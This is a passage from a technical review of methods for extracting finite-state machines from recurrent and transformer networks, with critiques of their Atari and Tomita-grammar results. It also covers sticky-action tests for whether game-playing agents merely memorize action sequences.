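The second set of known cases is the seven Tomita grammars from formal language research. Each grammar accepts some strings of zeros and ones and rejects others. Grammar 4, for example, accepts any string that doesn't contain three zeros in a row. Koul and colleagues treated accepting and rejecting as two actions and rewarded the correct one after the last symbol. They needed a bottleneck only for the hidden state, because each observation was already either 0 or 1.

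With both eight and sixteen units in the bottleneck, they recovered the exact minimal machines for grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, which have between two and five states. Grammars 5 and 6 caused trouble:

| Grammar | What it accepts | States needed | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Even numbers of both zeros and ones | 4 | 115 states, 96% correct | 4 states, 100% correct |
| 6 | Numbers of zeros and ones that differ by a multiple of three | 3 | 12 states, 98% correct | 11 states, 99% correct |

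In their text, Koul and colleagues mention only grammar 6 as an exception. The two failures probably have different causes. The original network for grammar 5 was 100% accurate, and a larger bottleneck solved the problem, so the smaller one must have lost information. The original network for grammar 6 was only 99% accurate, so a faithful description of it should not match the grammar either. In both grammars every symbol changes the correct state, so an error anywhere in the string usually carries through to the end.

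### Why these tables were easy to fill

The Mode Counter results show that the bottlenecks can preserve the difference between reactive, open-loop and memory-using policies. But the environments also made it easy to record enough transitions. The largest Blind table had 104 cells and the largest Tracker table 455. Random noise made observations vary between episodes, even in Blind, where the modes followed a fixed sequence, so more play kept producing new combinations of state and observation. Because different observations had arrived in the same state, it was possible to tell from the machine that the network ignored them.

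Each environment also had only one correct way to behave. A network could not get a perfect score in Amnesia by counting or in Blind by looking. What the network did, what its recorded behaviour required and what the task required were all the same, so the experiments could not show which of the three the method measures.

Koul and colleagues did not test an environment where an agent could score perfectly either by looking or by counting, although their settings allow one. In such an environment, four modes could follow a fixed sequence, as in Blind, but each would last one step and every observation would be informative, as in Amnesia. Each state of the machine would occur with only one kind of observation, so the table would have the same gaps as the one for the bench and the tree. Whether the machine counted as blind or reactive would again depend on how the program handles those gaps,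 not on the network. A deterministic Atari game is closer to this environment than to the three that Koul and colleagues used.

Scores on standard control tasks suggest that minimization can change behaviour where blanks matter. In Lunar Lander the agent lands a spacecraft, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Both begin each episode from a slightly different situation, so new play can reach combinations that the recordings missed. Higher scores are better in both:

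| Task | Results from | Score before minimization | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Ecosyste.ms | 198 | 115 |
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 180.4 | 165 |
| Lunar Lander | Danesh and colleagues | 204.9 | 147 |
| Acrobot | Ecosyste.ms | −73.95 | −89.4 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | −77.1 | −80 |
| Acrobot | Danesh and colleagues | −77.1 | −86 |

A minimized machine that behaved like the original would score the same, apart from luck in the test episodes, and luck is unlikely to explain six falls out of six. A likely cause is that the machine met combinations of state and observation for which the minimizer had chosen a next state without any evidence. Scores in Cart Pole, a simpler balancing task, stayed at the maximum of 500. Koul et al. and Danesh et al. also report no change in any of their deterministic Atari games, as expected if no new combination could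 come up. But for another Atari game, Chopper Command, Ecosyste.ms lists a fall from 4,000 to 1,890. If that game was deterministic too, unrecorded combinations can't easily explain the fall, so minimization may also lower scores in some other way.

Another objection, from Danesh and colleagues, is that minimization merges states to make the machine small, without regard to what the states mean to a person. They found that frames showing quite different situations often ended up in the same state. Partly for this reason, they prefer to study the larger machine.

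### Extracting machines with queries

Koul and colleagues watch what the network does in its environment. Another approach is to choose inputs and see how the network responds, which avoids blank cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this for networks that accept or reject strings.

They used L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which keeps a table of strings and possible endings and runs every combination through the network. L\* treats two strings as leading to the same state if the network gives the same output after every ending tried so far, which is a practical way to group histories by their continuations. Once the table covers every symbol from every state, L\* builds a complete candidate machine. It then needs either confirmation that the machine matches the network or a counterexample,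 a string on which they disagree.

Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues compare L\*'s proposed machine with a second, rougher one, which they get by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with just one. When the two machines classify a string differently, they run that string through the network to see which machine is wrong. If the proposed machine is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L\* extends its table. If the rougher machine is wrong, they split one of its regions. The process stops when the two machines classify every string the same way or time runs out.

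The final machine has a separate state only where some actual input to the network required one, so it avoids the unnecessary states that a poor division of the hidden states can create. But agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network. In one test, the procedure stopped at a two-state machine that described the network badly.

Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. Their network for grammar 6 was 99.94% accurate on test strings, yet the machine extracted from it matched the grammar exactly. This machine captured the intended rule better than Koul and colleagues' result did, but it was a slightly inaccurate description of the network because it left out the network's mistakes.

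In harder tests, Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated machines and recovered the original machine exactly in 36 cases. They also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network learned to recognize simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the procedure found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Trying random strings for 400 seconds found no counterexample beyond the one supplied at the start. But the email network's behaviour was too irregular for a small machine to capture, and the last machine L\* proposed before time ran out had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing.

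This method is harder to apply to a game-playing policy because it needs a short list of possible inputs, and Pong produces images. A researcher could use the codes from an observation bottleneck as the list and choose one recorded frame to represent each code. But many sequences of these frames could never occur in a game, with the ball jumping across the screen from one step to the next. The network's responses to such sequences would still reveal what it computes, but they might reveal little about how it behaves in games that can occur.

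### Extracting machines by grouping hidden states

Older methods also divide up the hidden states, but fix the division in advance. Christian Omlin and Lee Giles's 1996 method cuts the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals. Weiss and colleagues tried it with only two intervals per unit. Even their smallest networks then had $2^{50}$ possible states, and the method couldn't build a complete machine in 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, though they were often over 99% accurate on those they could process.

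Weiss and colleagues suggest that this accuracy may mean very little. With so many possible states, almost every hidden state the network visited could have been given its own machine state, and the machine would then have been just a record of the run. Learned bottlenecks can have the same problem. For Atari, Koul and colleagues used hidden-state bottlenecks with at least 64 units, which allows more than $10^{30}$ codes.

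Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from a record of this kind and then simplify it. They run a few hundred short strings through a network and build a tree with one state for each prefix. They can merge two states if the network produces the same output in both and its hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them exceeds $1 - \kappa$ for a small threshold $\kappa$.

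The resulting machine depends heavily on the threshold. For grammar 2, which accepts repetitions of one two-symbol pattern, a loose threshold of 0.5 merged so much that the machine accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold of 0.01 gave a correct machine with many surplus states. Ordinary minimization could then remove these safely, because by then the machine either accepted or rejected every string.

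With the strict threshold and 300 strings, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered grammars 1 to 6 every time and grammar 7 in three of five attempts. A simpler method, which sorts hidden states into 20 clusters and chooses each cluster's transitions by majority vote among its members, also recovered the first six grammars but was right only 57% of the time on grammar 7.

This approach is more cautious about missing information than the Paull–Unger procedure, which allows two states to merge if nothing recorded shows that they differ. Merrill and Tsilivis also require the hidden states to be similar, which is some evidence that the network will behave alike from both in future, including after observations that nobody has recorded. It isn't proof, because a small difference in hidden state can grow over many steps. The similarity also doesn't show which action the network would take after an observation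 it has never received.

How long a network has trained also affects extraction. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network for grammar 6 after 2 and 20 rounds of training. It was 100% accurate on test strings both times, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the right machine from the later version. They think continued training compresses the hidden states, moving those with the same meaning together. The merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed in their network for odd and even numbers of ones fits this idea. The hidden states began to merge just as the network's error on its training strings reached zero. Different strings ended up with the same hidden state, so van Rossem and Saxe could use the hidden states as machine states without rounding them.

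### Machines from transformers

Transformers compute each output from the whole sequence so far, without a hidden state that passes from one step to the next. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) still extracts machines from small transformers by treating the activations just before the output layer as the state. It uses a version of L\* that allows any number of state labels instead of only "accept" and "reject", which a policy with several actions would also need.

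They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols to name the correct machine's state after each symbol, then tested them on strings of 100. For five of the six simple languages that transformers can learn, the researchers recovered the right machine in every run. For the sixth, which accepts any string that begins with a one, they recovered it in two of three runs, and in one run the transformer had failed to learn the language.

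Extraction was especially useful when the training data had gaps. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings that the language accepts. One language accepts only strings of ones, so a single zero should lead to a permanent rejecting state, but the training data contained no zeros. The extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions perfectly on the test strings but lacked this state. This showed that the transformers had definite but incorrect behavior on inputs outside their training data.

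The transformers didn't learn Parity, the language of strings with an odd number of ones. On average, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and by the end of the test strings they did no better than guessing. In two runs out of three, the procedure still extracted the correct machine. The search for counterexamples starts with the shortest strings, and the transformers were still right on those. Over all three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 49.6% of predictions for the last ten symbols, about what chance would give with two states. Anyone who judged the extraction by whether it recovered the known answer would have counted two of the runs as successes, although the machines did not describe the networks.

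## What the extracted machines showed in Atari

Nobody knew in advance what the right machine for an Atari game would look like. Koul and colleagues trained a recurrent network for each of six deterministic games, extracted machines from each network, and inferred from their tables what the network had learned. Two years later, a team that included Koul and Fern analysed machines of the same kind in a different way and reached different conclusions about some of the games.

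### Six games

Every network had the same design. Four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, turned a single greyscale frame into a list of features. A 32-unit recurrent layer (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) carried the hidden state, and a final layer gave the probability of each action. Koul and colleagues trained the networks with A3C, a reinforcement-learning method in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network.

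They tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes in each game, with 64 or 128 units for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the observations. The ranges below cover all four:

| Game | Network's score | States before minimization | Observations before | States after | Observations after | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 373–383 | 371–374 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
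| Bowling | 60 | 26–49 | 1 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,583–1,898 | 1,514–1,874 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495–1,931 | 1,457–1,921 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,040–1,430 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 1,167–2,605 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 97–100 |

Koul and colleagues called the Pong policy reactive and the Freeway and Bowling policies open-loop. They concluded that the other three used both memory and observations.

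In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and the network pressed Up at every step. A policy that repeats one action uses neither observations nor memory, so "open-loop" and "reactive" are both correct labels for it. Ignoring the traffic lowered the network's score. Koul and colleagues list an average of 21 for their network, against 30.3 for a standard network agent without recurrence.

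The Bowling policy performs an opening series of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues say this pattern is hard to notice by watching the agent play. The evidence for it is unusually direct because, even before minimization, the observation bottleneck gave every frame the same code, so the recurrent layer received the same input at every step. The network still scored 60 without fine-tuning. With only one code, the transition table had a single column, so there were no missing combinations for the minimizer to fill in.

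The size of the hidden-state bottleneck affected how the Bowling agent played but not its score. With 64 units the minimized machine had 33 states, and with 128 units it had 24. Two minimal one-column machines of different sizes can't perform the same series of actions forever, and machines this small must diverge within about 60 steps.

The method worked less well in Breakout and Space Invaders. Inserting the bottlenecks cut the Breakout score from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning recovered only about half of the original score. Koul and colleagues blame rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. For example, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board in Breakout, but the quantized network didn't press it and ran out of time. In these two games, the finding that the policy uses both memory and observations therefore applies to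 a retrained network that plays clearly worse than the original.

### A Pong player that sees one frame

In the three-state Pong machine, each state stands for one action. Koul and colleagues report that every observation leads to the same next state from all three, which would make the policy reactive. The network received one frame at a time, so a reactive policy couldn't tell which way the ball was moving. It could still keep its paddle level with the ball, though it is surprising that it would win every point that way.

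In a deterministic game, though, a player can use a frame that occurs at only one moment as a clock, and then it doesn't need to know where the ball is going.

The number of observations in the table is another reason for doubt. In a reactive machine with three states, each column repeats a single entry, so merging identical columns should leave at most three observations. The reactive Amnesia machine fits this pattern, with four states and four observations, but the Pong machines kept between 10 and 12 observations.

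Either the next state sometimes depended on the old one, which would mean that the policy wasn't reactive, or the columns had blanks in different places, as in this example:

| Old state | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Up | ? | Up |
| Up | ? | Up | ? |
| Down | ? | ? | Up |

Every recorded entry here leads to Up, but no two columns are identical. Each column of three cells can have entries in seven combinations of rows, which allows 21 different columns for a machine that looks reactive, so ten or twelve would be easy to reach. The most likely explanation is therefore that most of these groups of frames had never occurred in all three states, and that Koul and colleagues called the policy reactive because nothing recorded contradicted that description.

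One of the four Pong machines also had four states. The agent had only three actions, so two of those states must produce the same action. In a reactive machine, those two states would behave alike and the minimizer would merge them. Unless it missed a possible merge, this machine used its previous state.

### Starting from the larger machine

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, the first version of their 2021 paper, compare a minimal machine to the shortest possible program for a task, which is rarely the easiest one to read. They keep the machine as it was before minimization and simplify only the way they draw it:

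- They replace a chain of states that always follow one another with a single arrow, labelled with the length of the chain.
- If the machine goes round a loop only once each time it gets there, they unroll the loop into part of a chain.
- They combine several arrows between the same two states into one, labelled with the number of observations.
- They shorten the start and end of an episode, when actions have no effect, to a single arrow.

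What remains in the drawing are the decision points. To find out why the machine takes one branch and not another, they compare a frame $o$ that leads down the first branch with a frame $o'$ that leads down the second. They call this differential saliency, and it adapts an existing method called integrated gradients. Let $f$ be the output of one unit in the observation bottleneck just before rounding. The contribution of pixel $i$ to the difference between the frames is

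$$S_i(o, o') = (o_i - o'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}\big(o' + \alpha(o - o')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages how strongly the unit responds to that pixel as one frame gradually blends into the other. The pixels' contributions add up to $f(o) - f(o')$. Danesh and colleagues calculate a map for every unit whose rounded value differs between the two frames, then average the sizes of the contributions.

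A pixel that is the same in both frames always gets zero because of the factor $o_i - o'_i$. The map can therefore explain why two frames led to different branches, but it leaves out anything the network relies on that looks the same in both.

The last step, functional pruning, tests whether a branch matters for the score. At each decision point, Danesh and colleagues remove branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken the removed branch, they make it take the most common one instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, they make the removal permanent. If no decision points remain, they call the result a pruned open-loop policy.

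### The decision point in Pong

The Pong network won each point with nearly the same "kill shot". Its machine had 384 states, and after the reductions only one of them, state 197, was a decision point. The machine entered that state once per point, and three loops led from it back to itself.

The frames that sent the machine into two of those loops were almost identical. The saliency map marked the area of the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the ball's position differed very slightly between the frames. Danesh and colleagues traced this difference to the start of the round, where the ball's position is minutely different in odd and even rounds. A small difference remained when the machine reached state 197, and the network responded to it.

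Pruning removed all but one of the loops, leaving 271 states, and the machine still scored 21. One series of paddle movements could therefore win every round from either of the ball's two starting positions. An odd–even difference would account for two loops but not the third, so it may not be the whole explanation.

Danesh and colleagues conclude that the network might as well have ignored the screen, which is correct as far as the score goes. But state 197 is one of the few places where the network received different frames in the same state, and it reacted to the difference even though the ball had moved only slightly. The whole machine had 369 observation codes for 384 states, which suggests that most states occurred with only one code. What the network would have done in those other states if the ball had been in another place is unknown.

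With smaller bottlenecks, the Pong machine had 383 states and no decision points. This version must either have played odd and even rounds alike or used its own state to track which kind of round it was in. Bottleneck size can therefore affect whether a Pong machine responds to the screen.

### Seven games without decision points

Danesh and colleagues analysed five of the original six games, leaving out Freeway, and added Ms. Pac-Man and the submarine game Seaquest. These are the results with 64 units for the hidden state and 100 for the observations:

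| Game | Decision points before pruning | States before | Observations before | States after pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 630 | 552 | 546 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 1,097 | 1,095 | 1,097 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 5 | 1,659 | 1,608 | 1,598 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 895 | 876 | 776 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 2 | 384 | 369 | 271 | 21 | 21 |
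| Seaquest | 18 | 2,244 | 2,261 | 1,834 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 1,914 | 1,852 | 1,832 | 1,820 | 1,820 |

No decision points remained after pruning in any game, including with 32 and 50 units, although some of those machines had more decision points before pruning, with 102 in Space Invaders and 46 in Seaquest. A state can become a decision point only if the machine visits it more than once. A smaller bottleneck is more likely to give two moments the same code, so the count partly reflects how coarsely the bottleneck divides the hidden states.

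In Ms. Pac-Man, 15 of the 34 decision points came at the start or end of the game. Most of the branches occurred only once per episode, and no transition occurred more than four times. At one decision point, the saliency map mainly highlighted a spot in the middle of the maze where Ms. Pac-Man was in one frame but not the other. Danesh and colleagues consider such features arbitrary landmarks because pruning the branches raised the score by 20 points.

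Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with R2D2, a later training method for recurrent agents, again using a GRU. These networks scored much higher in some games, with about 51,000 points in Space Invaders and more than 380,000 in Seaquest. As before, no machine had decision points after pruning, and the Pong and Boxing machines had none even before it. They write that R2D2 did better than A3C in every game they studied, but by their own numbers it scored only 18 or 19 in Bowling, against A3C's 60.

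### Whether the networks were the same

The two studies disagree most clearly about three games. Pong was reactive in the first and ended up open-loop in the second. Boxing used both observations and memory in the first, but its machine in the second had no decision points. Bowling had a single observation in the first and hundreds in the second, even with bottlenecks of the same size:

| Game | 2018 machine before minimization | 2020 machine before minimization | 2020 machine after minimization |
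|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 380 states, 374 observations | 384 states, 369 observations | 4 states, 10 observations |
| Boxing | 1,173 states, 1,167 observations | 1,097 states, 1,095 observations | 14 states, 101 observations |
| Bowling | 49 states, 1 observation | 630 states, 552 observations | 4 states, 12 observations |

The simple explanation may be that the two studies used different networks, but the evidence is mixed. According to the instructions for the second study's code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Differential_IG* (2020), users should load models trained with the first study's code. Ecosyste.ms also says that the first study's code comes with trained recurrent networks, so users only have to train new bottlenecks. In Space Invaders, the original network in the first study and the machine in the second both scored exactly 1,820, which would be quite a coincidence if the two networks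 had been trained separately. Matching scores in Pong and Boxing are weaker evidence, because strong agents often reach 21 and 100 in those games.

On the other hand, Danesh and colleagues describe a network with eight filters in its last convolutional layer, while Koul and colleagues describe one with four. If both descriptions are right, the networks are different. We can't tell from the Bowling machines whether they are, because a new observation bottleneck could have separated frames that the old one merged, even with the same network.

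But the disagreement also appears within the second study, so different networks can't be the main reason for it. When Danesh and colleagues minimized their own machines for comparison, the two Boxing machines went from no decision points to 14 and 19, although the network and the recorded play stayed the same.

### How one run gets both labels

Minimization reduces the number of states but does not penalize extra observations. A machine that ignores the screen needs about one state per step to produce a series of actions with no repeating pattern. If every moment has its own frame, a machine that uses the screen needs only one state for each distinct action. Minimization therefore favors a machine that depends on the screen whenever the observation codes allow it.

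Merging states creates the dependence on frames. Suppose two states in Boxing both have the action "punch". In the recorded run, the first state was followed by a step left on frame 200, and the second by a step right on frame 700. Neither frame occurred in the other state, so nothing in the recording rules out merging them. The merged state leads left on frame 200 and right on frame 700, which makes it a decision point. This would happen even if the network had ignored the screen and only counted steps.

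Counting decision points in the larger machine has the opposite bias. If no frame recurs in a game and a purely reactive network gives each frame its own state, each state has only one recorded successor, as in the table for the bench and the tree. Danesh and colleagues' criterion would therefore classify the policy as open-loop.

The Pong machine with smaller bottlenecks had 383 states and 369 observations, so its table had 141,327 cells. Two minutes of play at fifteen decisions a second would fill at most 1,800 of them, or 1.3%. With so few cells filled, minimization can produce a reactive machine from the same run that a count of decision points would classify as open-loop, whatever kind of network played.

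The same bias explains why the Bowling result changed. In 2018 the observation bottleneck reduced all frames to one code, so the minimizer had no differences between observations to use, and the resulting machine ignored the screen. The 2020 bottleneck produced 552 codes, which the minimizer used to reduce the machine to four states, and the Bowling policy seemed to depend on the screen.

### What pruning proves

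Pruning is an experiment because forcing the machine down another branch can change what it does. It must have done so in Ms. Pac-Man, since the score changed. If pruning a response leaves the score unchanged, the agent didn't need that response to get its score in that game, but the network may still have been using the frame. In Pong, for example, the network's next state depended on the frame until Danesh and colleagues removed the choice between branches.

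The result also shows a little more than that some fixed series of actions exists for every deterministic game. If a compact player had only three states, for staying, moving up and moving down, pruning it to one successor per state would leave it repeating a short cycle of paddle movements, and it would presumably lose. Pruning worked in Atari because the machines had a separate state for almost every moment of the game, or of a round in Pong. But the imaginary reactive network would have had that too, so a machine that still plays well after pruning doesn't show that the network was counting.

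### Loops and counters

Unrolling loops raises a separate problem. Suppose a machine reaches state S at step 100 and goes to X, then returns to S at step 140 and goes to Z. S is a decision point, because the state is the same both times and only the frame can explain the different transitions.

Unrolling the loop replaces S with two copies. The first leads to X and the second to Z, so neither is a decision point. The second copy also records that the machine has already gone round the loop once, which S did not. This is harmless when the aim is to simplify a drawing, but treating the unrolled version as evidence that the policy was open-loop would credit the network with a counter that the analysis added and the original machine lacked.

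Danesh and colleagues state that their reductions leave the underlying machine unchanged. The pruned Pong machine needs no extra counter, since it repeats the same loop in every round. Some other results are harder to explain. A machine without decision points can only follow one path and then repeat a single loop until the game ends. One of the pruned R2D2 machines for Seaquest had 1,872 states and scored 381,000. It would have to average more than 200 points per action, or get most of its score by repeating one fixed loop while the enemies around it changed.

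Such a loop may exist, or the counts may leave out the decisions needed to exit loops that Danesh and colleagues had unrolled. The second explanation would fit their description of the five decision points in Bowling as the ones their reductions revealed. But the table's count of 34 for Ms. Pac-Man includes the start and end of the game, which another of the reductions removes.

### The objection from determinism

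Danesh and colleagues expected readers to call the result trivial, since a deterministic game always has an equally good open-loop policy and search programs had already found good fixed plans for some Atari games. They reply that a trained network need not learn such a plan, and that most of theirs had not, since their machines branched on observations. They would have expected a network to use the screen meaningfully, because that allows a more compact and general policy. Instead, they found that the machines branched on details that made no difference to the score.

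In a deterministic game, however, their method can easily miss a meaningful use of the screen. Even if a network moves its paddle towards the ball at every step, its machine may contain only a chain of states with one successor each, which the reductions replace with an arrow. A response to the screen appears as a branch in the machine only if the same state occurs with different frames. In Pong, Danesh and colleagues found that the frames at such a state differed by a tiny shift in the ball's position, so it isn't surprising that the response looked meaningless.

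### Control tasks with varied starts

Danesh and colleagues also analysed three control tasks in which every episode starts a little differently. No fixed list of actions can balance a pole from every starting position, so here some observations should be necessary, and pruning did leave decision points in place:

| Task | Units (state, observation) | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
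|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 4, 4 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 4, 4 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 32, 32 | 195 | 184 | 180.5 | 172.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 32, 64 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.4 |

In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pruned machine mostly alternates between one state that pushes left and another that pushes right. While pushing left, it switches once the pole's velocity rises above a threshold. While pushing right, it switches based on the pole's angle as well as its velocity. If these two rules give different actions for the same observation, the agent's action depends on which way it was already pushing. The policy would then use memory slightly, even though the current observation already includes every position and velocity.

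The Acrobot machine also has two main states, which apply torque in opposite directions at the joint between the two links. The first keeps pushing until the lower link can rise no further, and the second adds to the swing as gravity pulls the link back. Alternating between them builds enough momentum to reach the target height. Danesh and colleagues could not find a description like this for the minimized Acrobot machine, in which every state was connected to every other.

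The Lunar Lander machines remained complicated after pruning, which removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one and 19 of 249 from the other. Both still had more than 1,300 states. The saliency maps still made sense, though. Distance to the ground mattered most at most decision points, while at the first one the craft's horizontal and vertical speeds determined which engine to fire.

These results show that functional pruning can keep responses that an agent needs, so the complete loss of decision points in Atari wasn't inevitable. But they don't separate the effect of the network from that of the environment, because the control tasks differ from the Atari games in their starts, observations and networks. A fairer comparison would be to prune one Atari network's machine twice, once with identical games and once with varied ones.

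### Atari with randomness

Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness in preliminary experiments, but could not extract machines they could analyse. Episodes shared some states, but most of the states in each episode occurred only in that episode.

They suggest two explanations. Their method may be at fault, for example because the bottlenecks divide the hidden states too finely or because the reductions don't simplify enough. Or the networks may have stored many action series from training, and may respond to a new situation by following whichever series fits it best. Such an agent would look at the screen to choose a series, then mostly ignore the screen while following it.

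We can't tell from the extracted machines which explanation is right, because both predict many new states in every new episode. The explanations differ in what the agent would do if something disturbed the game halfway through a series. An agent that follows stored series would continue the current one or switch to another, whereas an agent that controls its paddle from moment to moment would adjust to the change.

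## Tests that only watch behaviour

Researchers can also test an agent using only its behaviour, without examining its network. They can add noise to the game, so that a fixed series of actions stops working, and see whether the score drops. Or they can record many games and measure how much earlier frames help to predict the agent's next action. Neither approach requires a transition table, so the results don't depend on how a bottleneck groups hidden states or how a minimizer fills in missing entries.

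### The Brute

The Brute, which Machado and colleagues used to show how far memorization alone can go, stores the paths it has tried in a tree. Each node of the tree stands for one history, meaning the exact series of actions and observations since the start of the episode. When an episode ends, the Brute works backwards along the path it took and updates the value of each action:

$$\hat{q}(h, a) = r + \max_b \hat{q}(h', b)$$

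Here $r$ is the reward that followed action $a$ after history $h$, and $h'$ is the longer history that resulted. The agent gives actions it has never tried a value of $-\infty$. In the next episode it takes the action with the highest value at each node, except for an occasional random action that may find a better path.

In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn what an action does, and the best path is a fixed list of actions. The frames stored in the tree add no information, because the actions already determine them. With noise, the same actions can lead to different frames, and each new frame starts a new branch. Strictly speaking, the Brute is then no longer blind, since its choice depends on every frame so far. But it treats two histories that differ by a single pixel as unrelated, so it can't apply what it learned after one to the other.

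### Sticky actions

The noise that Machado and colleagues recommend is called sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's choice $a_t$ with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it carried out last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The usual value of $\varsigma$ is 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the documentation for the Arcade Learning Environment, this was the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no delay. At this value, a new action starts a third of a frame late on average. If each choice lasts four frames, the emulator skips the whole choice only about 0.4% of the time.

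Stickiness matters only when the agent changes its action, because repeating "up" makes no difference if the next action is also "up". Suppose a memorized series changes action 20 times. The probability that every change happens on time is

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$$

so the series runs exactly as planned in about 0.3% of episodes. On average, five of the 20 changes come late. One late change may not cost any points, but a blind policy can't correct for it. If the paddle starts moving a frame late and stops on time, it ends up slightly out of place, and later errors can add to this one.

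Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods. DQN (deep Q-network) is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action from the last four frames. The other method, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, makes similar estimates from hand-designed features, which describe the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 episodes:

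| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), no noise | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

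Without noise, the Brute beat both learners, Sarsa(λ) and DQN, in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Sarsa(λ) lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders, although Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. With 24 training runs in each condition, chance is unlikely to explain Sarsa(λ)'s loss. But the loss doesn't show that Sarsa(λ) memorized anything, since delayed actions can make a game harder for any player.

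The Brute can miss good fixed series, so its low scores don't show that such series are rare. In Freeway it averaged 1.1, although the network that Koul and colleagues trained scored 21 by pressing Up at every step. Go-Explore, an algorithm described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), searches for fixed series more effectively. It stores promising situations, restores the emulator to one of them, tries random actions from there, and keeps the best series of actions leading to each situation. *First return, then explore* reports that the resulting series beat average human scores in all 55 games tested, although its table puts the series for Private Eye slightly below the human average. In Bowling, Go-Explore found a series that scored 247, compared with 60 for the blind policy that Koul and colleagues found.

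### Random starts

An older remedy is to begin each episode with a random number of no-ops (actions that do nothing), usually between 0 and 30. In most games the emulator reaches a different state after each number of no-ops, so a single fixed series of actions no longer suits every episode.

After the no-ops, however, the game is deterministic again. An agent could memorize one series of actions for each of the 31 possible starts, recognize the start from the first few frames, and ignore the screen for the rest of the episode. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with random no-op starts, and that the no-ops have no effect at all in Freeway. Sticky actions are a harder test because they can disturb the game whenever the agent changes its action, throughout the episode. They would also better test whether an agent chooses among stored series, which Danesh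 and colleagues suspected their networks of doing in noisy games.

Another kind of noise sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one, which can hurt even an agent that reads the screen perfectly. In the game Q\*bert, an agent loses a life if it makes one wrong jump near the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by doing nothing before it reaches the edge, because the emulator is unlikely to repeat the old jump for long.

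### What a surviving score shows

If an agent scores well with sticky actions, and no fixed series of actions could score as well under the same noise, the agent must be using its observations. The second condition matters in Freeway, where a blind policy could pass the test by always pressing Up. That policy changes action at most once, at the very start, so sticky actions barely affect it.

An agent that keeps its score under sticky actions doesn't necessarily use memory. DQN kept nearly all of its score in the five games, yet it has no hidden state and is a reactive policy if its four stacked frames count as one observation. Sticky actions hide from the agent which action the emulator carried out last, but the chosen action nearly always takes effect before the agent's next choice, so the agent gains little by keeping track of this.

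A falling score is harder to interpret. The agent may have been following a fixed series of actions, or it may have been responding to the screen and reached situations it had never met in training. The noise may also have made the game harder.

### Noise in training and noise at test time

Machado and colleagues trained separate agents with and without noise, so the two DQN scores for each game come from different networks. The comparison shows that DQN can learn to play a noisy game, but it doesn't show what DQN learns in a deterministic one. The score without noise could have come from a network that had memorized a series of actions, and the score with noise from a network that had learned to respond to the screen.

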